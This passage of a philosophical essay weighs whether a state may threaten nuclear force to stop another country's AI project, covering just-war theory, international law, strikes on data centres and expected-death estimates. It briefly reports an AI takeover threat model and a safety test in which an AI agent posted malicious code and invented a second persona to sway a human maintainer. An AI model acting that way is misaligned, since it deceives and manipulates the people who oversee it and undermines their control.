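A could argue that B's citizens fall within Farrell's principle because they are not really bystanders. In a democracy, they elect the government that permits the project. Their taxes may subsidise it, their savings may be invested in it, and they may use the company's products every day. If B's voters had the danger explained to them and chose to go ahead, they would seem to bear at least some responsibility.

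Responsibility for a policy comes in degrees, and most citizens have very little. One vote or one subscription makes almost no difference to whether a laboratory trains an AI system. Many people will have voted against the government, or for it for reasons unrelated to AI, such as its pension policy. Under a dictatorship they may have had no vote. Those who did support the project may have believed experts who told them it was safe. Such people might fairly have to bear some costs of stopping it, such as higher prices under sanctions, but sharing a small part of the blame for a reckless policy does not make someone liable to be killed for it.

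The argument also has awkward implications. An investor in A who owns shares in B's AI company has done more for the project than a farmer in B who has never heard of it, yet A's missiles would kill the farmer. If A had an AI project until last year, its citizens share whatever guilt comes from tolerating one. No version of the argument applies to children. During the Cold War, the theologian John Bennett asked how a nation could live with its conscience while preparing to kill twenty million children.

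### Ramsey's deterrent without murder

Ramsey condemned threats against cities but did not want the West to disarm. He looked for a deterrent that involved no intention to kill civilians, and thought the side effects of attacks on military targets could provide it. A large nuclear attack on missile bases, airfields and armies would kill a great many people nearby, however carefully the attackers aimed. He thought fear of those deaths would be enough to deter an aggressor. The defender could therefore say truthfully that it planned to hit only military targets, while warning that the attacks would also kill civilians.

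Walzer objects that Ramsey's policy depends too heavily on these civilian deaths for anyone to call them a side effect. If attacks on military targets killed few civilians, the policy would fail because the enemy would have too little to fear. Someone who designs a policy around an effect must accept responsibility for it.

Ramsey replies that deterrence depends only on the enemy fearing the deaths of people near the base. A commander who fired would need only to destroy the base, and could be delighted if everyone nearby escaped. It is therefore possible to rely on the enemy's fear of those deaths without intending them.

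That reply works for a state whose necessary military targets happen to lie near towns. Under Dworkin's test, it fails if the state would respond to civilians becoming safer by looking for new "military" targets closer to people, or by building larger warheads than the bases require. Such a state is choosing its attacks for the sake of the civilian deaths. A government that depended on those deaths for its safety would be under constant pressure to choose attacks this way.

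Proportionality is a harder problem for Ramsey. To deter a determined aggressor, the expected deaths would probably have to be far out of proportion to the value of the bases. Ramsey accepted this, but argued that threatening disproportionate harm can still be proportionate, because the threat should be weighed against world peace, not the destruction of a base. Walzer thought this abolished the limit, since peace is valuable enough to justify threatening any number of deaths. Ramsey's argument also brings back the problem he wanted to avoid, because a disproportionate attack would be wrong to carry out, and a defender who sincerely threatens one intends to do wrong.

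As a fallback, Ramsey suggested that merely owning nuclear weapons might deter, because an enemy can never be sure that the owner won't hit cities in the fury of war. He also suggested that, if necessary, a state could deliberately *appear* committed to hitting them. These are the policies of staying undecided and of bluffing, and they have the weaknesses already described.

Ramsey was thinking of a war in which destroying the enemy's bases would help the defender survive. A could apply his proposal by threatening to destroy B's military bases if B completed its AI system, leaving B's leaders to work out how many people live near the bases. But B has no invading army, and its air force has nothing to do with that system. A's only reason to threaten the bases would be the general suffering that would follow, much of it civilian deaths.

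### What the Iran war showed about data centres

A data centre looks like a better target than a city or an air base, because the danger comes from the machines inside it. Whether it is a lawful target became a practical question in 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against the Gulf states. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, in *Clouds of war* (2026), calls these the first documented deliberate attacks on commercial data centres in a military operation.

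The attacks affected civilians immediately. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported failures in banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. By August the two sides had hit at least five data centres, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Iran had attacked the Bahrain site again on 21 July, and the United States had attacked a data centre in Iran. In September Amazon still could not restore the Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

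An Iranian news agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, points out that an attacker must establish that role before attacking and, when in doubt, must presume that a building is civilian. A building becomes a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon do not by themselves make a data centre a military objective, because the particular building must be serving the armed forces or be about to.

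The arms-control researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the site was very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful. Legal scholars whom The Intercept (2026) consulted stressed that a military's use of cloud computing can make the cloud infrastructure a target. These experts disagree mostly about what the computers were doing, which outsiders do not know, and much less about the rule. Lawyers do disagree about buildings with both military and civilian uses. The United States and Israel treat the entire building as a military objective, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must still count damage to the civilian part when judging proportionality.

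These rules fit an AI project awkwardly. Under them, a data centre used to plan an army's supply routes is a lawful target in a war. A data centre where a private company is training a system that might kill everyone is a civilian building, unless the armed forces use it or plan to. The legal test is whether a building contributes to military action, and the risk of an accident doesn't count, however large. Many AI data centres may do some military work, since the American armed forces buy computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. That could make them lawful targets in a war, but for reasons unrelated to extinction.

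### A city, a remote data centre and the researchers

If a state threatens to attack another state's city, the threat depends on the other state's leaders caring about the people there, and non-combatant immunity forbids carrying it out. Naming a laboratory in the city as the official target would do little to justify a nuclear strike if a conventional bomb could destroy the laboratory.

The case for a nuclear strike is strongest when the target is a *remote data centre*. Suppose it is in a desert, a hundred kilometres from the nearest town, with 200 people on each shift. A wants to destroy the machines, would be glad if the staff left first, and could even warn them to leave. Their deaths would be a side effect, and if the system really did threaten everyone, 200 deaths would not be excessive. The building's civilian status seems a weak moral objection, though not a weak legal one, when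 its contents may kill everyone in the world.

A would struggle to explain why the weapon had to be nuclear. Attackers must take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, which includes choosing a less destructive weapon if it would be enough. Data centres depend on cooling equipment that stands in the open, and according to Kahn, Winter-Levy told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. Iran put Amazon's sites out of action for months with drones and missiles. A nuclear weapon would have a clear advantage only against a site deep underground, but reaching one takes an explosion at ground level, which produces the most fallout and so does the most harm to people downwind.

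A might also prefer a nuclear weapon because the flash would terrify B into abandoning its other projects. A's plan would then once again include frightening civilians, as well as destroying the machines.

AI researchers are legally civilians, although they are not bystanders like the farmer. *Clouds of war* notes that civilian staff at data centres may lose their protection if they directly participate in hostilities, and leaves open whether running a centre that serves an army would count. Training a model for a company in peacetime is surely not direct participation.

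Farrell's principle might seem to permit harming researchers who know that their work endangers everyone and continue anyway, but few are likely to fit that description. Many think their systems are safe, or that they are making them safer, and most contribute a small part that somebody else could supply. Killing them would also be unnecessary wherever a government could cut the power, seize the chips or arrest the people in charge, and it would not delete a system they had already built. In any case, researchers live in cities among people who do other jobs, so a nuclear threat against them also threatens their neighbours.

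### The law on threats

International law restricts threats as well as attacks. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars member states from "the threat or use of force" against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The main exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action that the Security Council authorises.

At the UN General Assembly's request, the International Court of Justice (1996) considered whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In a non-binding advisory opinion, the Court held that threat and use "stand together" under the UN Charter, meaning that if using force in certain circumstances would be unlawful, declaring a readiness to use it would be too. The Court applied the same reasoning to humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war. If an attack would violate that law, so would threatening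 it. The Court called the distinction between civilians and combatants a "cardinal principle", and a later article in Just Security reports universal agreement that the principle binds all states.

This is close to a legal version of the Wrongful Intentions Principle, but it applies to what a government declares rather than what it privately intends. A government therefore breaks the law by bluffing but not by secretly resolving to retaliate. A would break it twice, by threatening a country that has attacked nobody and by threatening to kill its civilians. Calling the attack retaliation would not help, since Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, also forbids reprisals against civilians.

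Article 51(2) of that treaty prohibits threats of violence "the primary purpose of which is to spread terror among the civilian population". A could reply that its primary purpose was to stop an AI project, and that it would be happy if B's civilians never heard of the threat. That might be a good defence if A delivered its warning privately, but it would be a poor one if A announced a deadline on television in the hope that frightened crowds would force B's leaders to give in. The treaty also places fewer limits on some of the states most likely to make such a threat. The United States has not joined it, and Britain and France stated when they ratified it that its new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons.

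The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, forbids its parties to possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, with no exception for emergencies. No nuclear-armed state has joined. When the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they never intended to join. They argued that it ignored the realities of international security, would not eliminate a single weapon, and was incompatible with the deterrence that they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years. They also denied that it changed their legal obligations. IPS found few acknowledgements of the ban at the 2026 review conference of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United Nations scheduled the ban treaty's own first review conference for 30 November to 4 December 2026.

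The nuclear powers are right that a treaty binds only the states that join it. Even if their argument about keeping the peace is correct, it applies to threats to retaliate for a nuclear or military attack. It does not support a new threat against a country for training a computer system.

A's lawyers would do better to cite a gap in the Court's opinion. The *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* records that the judges split seven to seven, and that the Court found, by its president's casting vote, that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict. The Court could not decide, however, whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's very survival was at stake. A could say that B's system threatens every state's survival. But B has attacked nobody, and retaliating after B had finished the system would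 not help any state to survive.

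## Can an extreme emergency override the ban on threatening civilians?

The judges of the International Court could not decide what the law permits when a state's survival is at stake. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) had already argued that a government is morally justified in deliberately attacking civilians in a "supreme emergency", a danger so grave and so close that it overrides non-combatant immunity. If he is right, A's leaders may have an excuse that the ordinary just-war rules do not give them.

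### Britain's bombers

Walzer took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Churchill, who used it in 1939 when he wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to stop Swedish iron ore from reaching Germany. Walzer thought Churchill had used it too soon, because the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle and Britain still trusted its navy. For Walzer, the danger in a supreme emergency must be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Imminent defeat isn't enough, even if a government says it is desperate, because the country may only lose a province or have to pay an indemnity. A horrifying danger that is still distant doesn't qualify either, because there is time to try something else.

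His one clear case is Britain from the fall of France in the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. He regarded Nazism as a threat to everything decent in human life, and Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. Bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany. They could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that of the planes that attacked their targets, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. They were accurate enough to hit a city, but could not reliably hit a factory. Late in 1940 Bomber Command told its crews to aim at city centres, and by early 1942 their orders were to aim at built-up areas rather than dockyards or aircraft factories.

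Walzer describes the decision to bomb German cities as wagering a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". Nobody could know that the bombing would prevent a German victory, but he thinks that leaders who had searched honestly for alternatives and found none had to take the bet. By mid-1942, Britain's leaders no longer had this excuse. In July, Churchill acknowledged that Russian resistance and America's entry into the war had opened other ways to win. The raids continued until 1945, and most of the German civilians they killed died after the emergency was over.

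He thinks Hiroshima does not qualify, because a government can't claim an emergency that it could end by changing its own aims. The bomb was supposed to make an American invasion of Japan unnecessary, but the United States could have tried to negotiate instead of demanding unconditional surrender.

The people of a bombed city keep their rights even in a true emergency, because they have done nothing to lose them. A leader who orders the bombing therefore does what he must and is still guilty of a crime. Walzer writes of such acts that "we say yes and no, right and wrong". This sounds like a contradiction, and *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (Primoratz, 2011) offers a tidier account. Two serious moral requirements conflict and one outweighs the other, but breaking the weaker one still leaves something to regret. Walzer wants leaders to feel more than regret, because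 he thinks people who refuse to call the killing murder will lose sight of when it stops being necessary.

### Deterrence as a permanent emergency

Walzer applied the same argument to nuclear deterrence, which he considered immoral. Without a deterrent, a country would have no defence against a nuclear attack or against a rival who threatened one to make it submit. These dangers last as long as the weapons do, so he concluded that supreme emergency had become "a permanent condition". He argued that governments threaten an evil in order to avoid doing it, and that doing it would be so terrible that the threat seems defensible by comparison.

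This excuse covers the threat but not the retaliation, so it is narrower than the excuse for the bombing. British bombers were supposed to prevent defeat by killing people, whereas a nuclear deterrent has already failed if it has to kill anyone. Walzer calls massive retaliation an act of pure destructiveness. He quotes the diplomat George Kennan, who said he would not want to strike an enemy's cities even if a nuclear attack had killed millions of Americans. Walzer thinks this must be the moral response, but that people should probably whisper it if they want deterrence to keep working. The emergency also creates a duty to look for a way out, and to take risks to find one.

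A permanent emergency is still an odd idea. The case of 1940 is persuasive partly because the emergency was short and people could see what would end it. Nearly fifty years after Walzer wrote, the nuclear powers still rely on the same threat. They may never have had a safe way to give it up, but a government that can excuse the threat indefinitely has little reason to look for a way.

### The trouble with thresholds

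Walzer's doctrine is a form of threshold deontology, the view that prohibitions such as the ban on killing the innocent hold until the harm of obeying them becomes great enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* illustrates this with torture. If the threshold is between two lives and a thousand, it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two people but permissible to torture one to save a thousand. In one version of the view, the threshold is lower for lesser wrongs, which would help A because threatening people is less bad than killing them.

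Nobody has given a satisfactory account of where a threshold should be. If a thousand lives are enough, it is hard to explain why 999 are not. A threshold can also reward you for endangering someone, which a sound rule would not do. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and a bomb hidden in a building threatens 999 people. You may not torture an innocent person to find the bomb, but if you lure one more person into the building, you may, and all 1,000 will survive.

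A natural reply is that the line is vague, like the line between a hill and a mountain, but sensible people can still judge the clear cases. *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, a paper on this problem, calls this appeal to judgement little more than bluff, because judgement needs a basis. We can judge whether a driver may break the speed limit to get a heart-attack patient to hospital, because speed limits exist to protect life and the driver is also trying to save one. But deontologists don't base the wrongness of murder on its results, so it is unclear how to weigh that wrongness against results. The theory does have this gap, but many people are more confident that some disaster would be bad enough to justify an exception than they are in any theory of how to weigh it.

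If B's system were certain to kill everyone, the exact threshold would hardly matter, since eight billion deaths would exceed any plausible one. But if extinction were only a risk, A would have to decide, with no principle to guide it, whether a one-in-ten chance was enough, or one in a thousand. A threshold would also have the odd result that A could make its threat permissible by increasing the danger. If the threshold were 10 per cent and A put the chance at 9 per cent, A could cross it by luring away B's safety engineers and so raising the risk.

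### The absolutist's answer

Absolutists don't have to defend a threshold for overriding the ban, because they believe no emergency could override it. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which is usually an exaggeration but would be literal here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that a truly moral person would not even think about breaking moral rules to avert a disaster. The encyclopedia calls this a rhetorical excess that comes from impatience with the question. But the impatience is partly justified, because a cabinet that has already discussed when it would massacre civilians may find it easier to believe that the time has come.

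Critics say that absolutists would let everyone die to avoid doing wrong themselves. An absolutist can answer that if A refuses to threaten B's cities and B's system kills everyone, B's builders are responsible for those deaths. A has only declined to use one means of preventing them, and it can still negotiate, sabotage the project or bomb the data centre. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez took the same view of resisting Soviet domination. The absolutist can also argue that an exception for emergencies gives power to anyone who can create an emergency. If a great enough danger makes murder permissible, a terrorist with a big enough bomb can make it permissible for us to murder anyone he names.

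These arguments are serious, but they don't fully answer the critics. Walzer says that leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law but may not sacrifice their countrymen. A person who dies rather than kill chooses only for herself, but by refusing to make the threat, A's leaders would be choosing for everyone alive, including the people of B, some of whom might prefer to risk the threat. The absolutist will say that nobody can authorise a leader to murder other people, which is true of an actual attack. It is harder to believe that humanity must accept extinction rather than make a threat that might never harm anyone.

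### Who may plead an emergency

As Primoratz reports, C. A. J. Coady objects that Walzer favours states. In his book, Walzer allows a government to kill civilians in an emergency, but not a rebel movement. Coady asks why rebels should not have the same excuse, and then why a huge corporation, or one person with no other way to survive, should not have it too. The exception was plausible because it was rare, and each extension makes it less rare, so Coady would deny it to everyone. Walzer later allowed that non-state terrorism might be justified against genocide. Primoratz would extend the exception to any people, with or without a state, because a people gives its members a shared past and future that a corporation does not.

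An AI catastrophe makes Coady's objection harder to answer. It would endanger everyone, so no government would have a special claim to act for the victims. If A may threaten B's cities to prevent extinction, a private group that shared A's fears and had obtained a terrible weapon could claim the same right. The group's threat would horrify most people who might accept A's. A could say that governments are more accountable and have better intelligence. These are reasons to trust A's judgement more, but the stakes are the same in both cases.

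Stephen Nathanson, another critic Primoratz discusses, worries that every side will believe it faces an emergency. He thinks many Americans would have said they faced one after the September 11 attacks, and that Osama bin Laden's supporters probably saw the United States as a threat to everything decent in their lives. Primoratz replies that people can misapply any rule, and that the remedy is a narrower exception. His own covers only the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land. Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, also limits the exception to genocide and ethnic cleansing, while Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, thinks Walzer's version is already narrow enough.

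A narrow definition of an emergency helps less when governments disagree about the facts. A might sincerely believe that B's system will exterminate everyone, while B sincerely believes that A is inventing the danger to subjugate B. Each could then claim that an emergency justifies threatening the other.

Brian Orend accepts that leaders in a supreme emergency will attack civilians but denies that doing so is right. In his view every option is wrong, and a country in mortal danger acts on something like animal instinct. He compares the country to a man who grabs a bystander as a shield against a murderer. The man does wrong, but we may excuse him if terror overwhelmed him. The philosopher Parkin also treats these emergencies as tragedies in which neither acting nor failing to act is justified.

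Primoratz replies to Orend that governments do not decide like terrified animals. Churchill's ministers and commanders discussed the bombing in committees, and they would have excluded a colleague who behaved that way. The objection applies even more strongly to A, whose leaders would plan their threat in advance and word it carefully. Orend's account also gives them no guidance. An excuse matters when others judge what a leader has done, but a leader who is still deciding needs to know whether the act is right.

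### Is an AI catastrophe grave and close enough?

Human extinction passes the test of gravity if anything does. In a later essay that Primoratz quotes, Walzer wrote that the end of a community is a greater loss than any we can imagine, "except for the destruction of humanity itself". His argument about Britain draws some of its force from the wickedness of the Nazis, whereas B's engineers may mean no harm. Their intentions affect how much we should blame them, but killing everyone by accident would be no less grave than doing it deliberately.

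Closeness is much harder to establish. In 1940 anyone with a newspaper could follow the German advance, but A's leaders would have to rely on disputed forecasts of what an unfinished system would do. They might argue that a danger counts as close when the last chance to prevent it will soon pass, even if the harm is years away. If nobody can stop a superintelligence once it exists, that last chance comes while life still looks normal. This seems a fair reading of Walzer, who cares about closeness because a government should first use any other means it has.

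But then A has to know which chance is the last. If B trains a more powerful system every year, alarmed officials can call each one the point of no return, and when nothing happens they can say they were just early. Churchill's plan for Norway shows what can happen when a government declares an emergency too soon. British strategists, in good faith, greatly overestimated the effect of cutting off Germany's ore. Britain mined Norwegian waters on 8 April 1940. Germany, which had known of the British plans for months, invaded Norway the next day, and its ore supply was safe for the rest of the war.

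Primoratz adds that there must be very strong reasons to believe that attacking civilians will avert the disaster and that nothing else will. Walzer allows leaders to wager when they can't be sure, but Primoratz denies that anyone may gamble with innocent lives. A would find Primoratz's condition hard to meet, because B might take the threat for a bluff and A could seldom be certain that it had tried everything else. Primoratz was writing about attacks, and a threat may deserve an easier standard, but it can't be much easier if the threat is sincere, since A would kill the people of B if the threat failed.

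### When the emergency is over

Suppose A's leaders make the threat and B completes its AI system anyway. If the system is safe, the emergency was never real. If it has escaped control, destroying B's cities will not bring it back under control. In 1941 the British could say that their bombs might still help prevent a Nazi victory, but A could not make a similar claim about its missiles. Necessity can excuse an act only while the necessity lasts, which is why Walzer condemned the later raids on Germany.

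The threat might still be excusable, because it has its effect before the system is finished, while the danger can still be averted. Walzer's view of deterrence has the same structure. But if A's leaders accept his reasoning, they know in advance that they will no longer have an excuse by the time they have to fire. They could still leave the decision open or bluff, which is roughly what Walzer thinks the nuclear powers do. Forming a sincere intention to retaliate, however, would be as hard as intending to drink Kavka's toxin, and if they succeeded, they would have resolved to commit a massacre that they knew no emergency would excuse.

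### Fear of extinction and fear of domination

A government might instead want to stop B because it expects B's superintelligence to obey B and fears that B would then dominate everyone else. That government could appeal to Walzer's defence of deterrence, which rests partly on the danger of nuclear blackmail. He thought no country should have to live at the mercy of a menacing great power because of a technological advance, and he did not require that power to be as evil as Nazi Germany.

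However, Walzer was defending threats to retaliate for a nuclear attack. Threatening B for building a superintelligence is more like threatening to destroy a country for building its first atomic bomb, and he did not defend that. Walzer says that as nuclear weapons spread, each new balance of terror is justified, or not, in the same way as the first. This suggests that a country in danger of falling behind may acquire its own deterrent. The frightened government will reply that a superintelligence might disable its deterrent. That risk is a reason to act early but not, by itself, a reason to threaten civilians.

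Walzer also rejects preventive war against a rival that is merely growing stronger. For a first strike to be legitimate, the rival must show an intent to injure and be preparing to do so, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He thinks Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 met this standard, because Egypt had massed troops near the border, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and announced that if war came it would aim to destroy Israel. Ordinary arms-race preparations don't meet it unless they break an agreed limit. A government that feared domination would therefore have a better case if B had signed a ban on superintelligence and was breaking it while menacing its neighbours. But the standard only covers when a state may go to war, and B's civilians keep their immunity even if it is met.

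Primoratz thinks losing political independence, however deplorable, never justifies killing civilians on a large scale. To use his exception, the government would need strong evidence that B meant to exterminate its people or drive them from their land. If B had already done this to others, the fear of domination might amount to a fear of genocide.

A government that fears extinction has a better claim to Walzer's exception than one that fears only domination, provided it isn't building a superintelligence itself. If it is, it has the same problem as defenders of the Hiroshima bombing, because it is citing a danger it is helping to create. A government that fears only domination will often be building one, since the obvious way to avoid being dominated is to finish first. A government that fears extinction can stop its own project, admit inspectors and ask B to do the same, and it can't claim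 to have looked for an alternative to threatening civilians until it has done so.

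## Comparing the risk of AI catastrophe with the risk of nuclear war

A leader who invokes an emergency to justify a terrible act, or the threat of one, is betting that it will prevent something worse. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, think the odds and the stakes determine whether to take the bet. Threshold deontologists also need the odds, to judge whether the danger has reached their threshold. Nobody knows the real odds, but a calculation with invented ones can show which matter most.

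### Expected deaths

Suppose that B will build its system unless A's threat stops it. Let

- *e* be the chance that the threat stops B;
- *c* be the chance that the system, once built, kills everyone;
- *r* be the chance that A retaliates if B builds the system anyway;
- *D* be the number of people who would die in an AI catastrophe;
- *W* be the number who would die in the retaliation.

If A makes no threat, the expected number of deaths is *c* × *D*. If A makes the threat and it works, nobody dies. If it fails, either the system kills everyone, in which case retaliation adds nothing to the total, or the system is harmless and A may kill *W* people for nothing. Counting only people now alive, the threat therefore lowers expected deaths if

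*e* × *c* × *D* > (1 − *e*) × *r* × (1 − *c*) × *W*

The left side is the expected number of people the threat saves by stopping B. The right side is the expected number of people A kills to punish B for building a system that would have hurt nobody.

For illustration, suppose the threat has an even chance of working, *D* is 8.3 billion (everyone alive) and *W* is 2 billion. If *c* is 10 per cent, the threat prevents 415 million deaths on average and causes 900 million multiplied by *r*. It lowers expected deaths only if *r*, the chance that A retaliates, is below about 46 per cent. If A is certain to retaliate, *c* must be above about 19 per cent.

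The result depends heavily on *e* and *W*. If A is certain to retaliate, the threat lowers expected deaths only when *c* is above these values:

| Chance that the threat stops B | Retaliation kills 100 million | Retaliation kills 2 billion | Retaliation kills 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 19% | 38% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 68% | 84% |

If, as MIRI thinks, extinction is the most likely result of building superintelligence, the threat passes in most of these cases. It passes partly because, when *c* is close to 100 per cent, nearly everyone A might kill was going to die anyway, so the formula counts destroying B as adding almost no expected deaths. This reasoning is disturbing. Few people would accept it from a doctor who killed dying patients, which is a reason to doubt that expected deaths are all that matters.

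### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *e* and *r* as independent, but B's leaders will be less afraid of a threat that A probably won't carry out. Suppose they can read A's intentions perfectly, that certain retaliation would have an even chance of stopping them, and that the threat's effectiveness falls in proportion to the chance of retaliation. If *c* is 10 per cent and *r* is 40 per cent, *e* is then only 20 per cent, and the threat saves 166 million people but kills 576 million. At that level of *c*, no value of *r* makes the threat worthwhile. The earlier result, that the threat is worthwhile if *r* is below 46 per cent, therefore depends on B overestimating how likely A is to retaliate, which makes the threat close to a bluff.

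Threats also raise the risk of accidental war. As A's deadline approached, both countries would put their forces on alert, and a false alarm could start a war even if B was about to give in. If *r* is 25 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, the threat saves a net 190 million people. An added 4 per cent chance of an accidental war that killed 5 billion people would cancel out that gain.

If B has nuclear weapons, it may fire back, and *W* must then include A's own people and anyone who dies in the wider war. The formula also assumes that stopping B removes the danger. If other developers would probably build a similar system a few years later, stopping B might only halve the risk, and *r* would have to be below 23 per cent instead of 46.

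### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. In lectures in Toronto that November, he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He attributed part of his alarm to a recent safety test, described in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). An AI agent had posted malicious code, and when a human maintainer got in its way, it invented a second persona to help persuade the maintainer that the code was reasonable.

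By a takeover, Christiano means a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. This would not necessarily cause human extinction. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover or soon after, but he would consider it a terrible outcome even if they survived.

His figures also cover AI development as a whole, including the chance that nobody builds anything so powerful in the period, whereas *c* is the chance of extinction once B's system exists. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk of takeover in the next year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that would slow them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Dividing the risk without precautions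 by this chance suggests that a superintelligence built in haste would have at least a 30 per cent chance of taking over, though this is a rough inference that Christiano did not draw himself. If half of such takeovers ended in extinction, *c* would be about 15 per cent, a little below the 19 per cent the example required.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent within the next decade, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" but worried about what AI might become if it began to improve itself. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10 per cent "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm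 Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that on another occasion he gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, but warned that "these numbers are all just gut feelings".

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, gives lower numbers. The institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. Assuming slow progress, the figure for 2100 was 2 per cent. Extinction is much worse than losing a tenth of humanity, so these experts would presumably put its probability lower still.

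Other writers doubt the scenario behind the high estimates. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think human and organisational change will set the pace, and they reject the idea that a superintelligence would simply overcome every obstacle. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If this view is right, a powerful system might do serious damage without being able to kill everyone, and people would have more time to notice and respond. Michael Vermeer also argues, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), that wiping out the whole species "wouldn't be that easy".

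Informed people also disagree about when the danger might arrive. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. They agreed, rightly, that even a 20 per cent chance called for serious plans. Inspections or safety research can be sensible across a wide range of probabilities, but whether a threat to destroy a country looks right or monstrous depends on where in that range the probability falls.

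### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

The most widely reported estimates come from a 2022 study in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues. According to Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*, the researchers calculated how much soot burning cities would send into the atmosphere in six wars, five between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia. They then used a climate model to work out how much the soot would dim and cool the earth, and a crop model to estimate the effect on harvests.

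Most of the deaths in a nuclear war would come from hunger. A war that used less than 3 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons could kill up to 2.5 billion people, according to Responsible Statecraft's *How even a limited nuclear war would destroy the planet* (2022). CBS News reported in *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia* that a study found more than 5 billion people would starve after a war between those two countries. The United States and Russia have a combined population of less than half a billion, so nearly all of the dead would be citizens of countries that had not attacked anyone.

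These figures may be too high. As *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* points out, Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food would stop and that people would do little to adapt. Other researchers, who assumed continued trade and rapid, large-scale adaptation, found that the world could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. That would take a great deal of cooperation just after a nuclear war. The amount of soot is also uncertain. *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* mentions a suggestion that in modern cities the blast could bury much of the fuel under concrete before it burned. It also notes that for a war with about a hundred small weapons, the Rutgers models predict cooling of one or two degrees over farmland, which would be unprecedented but far less than the ten degrees or more in the worst scenarios.

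The 2 billion deaths in the example are therefore a plausible figure for a serious war, not a worst case. A smaller attack on B might kill 100 million people if other countries prevented a famine and B could not fire back. The threat would then lower expected deaths even if *c* were only a little over 1 per cent. If B could fire back, the death toll might be closer to 5 billion.

### Future generations

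So far the calculation has included only people now alive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, whereas most people think the reverse. He reasoned that the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild and that the earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so extinction could prevent nearly all of human history. Utilitarians would regret the lost happiness, and Parfit thought people who cared more about science, art or moral progress also had reason to agree with him.

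If he is right, a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people and leaves 3 billion. His comparison is the best support for Yudkowsky's demand that diplomats rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war. In the example, with *c* at 10 per cent and retaliation certain, the threat increases expected deaths if only living people count. Adding 9.7 billion future people to *D*, about 75 years of births at the present rate, reverses the result.

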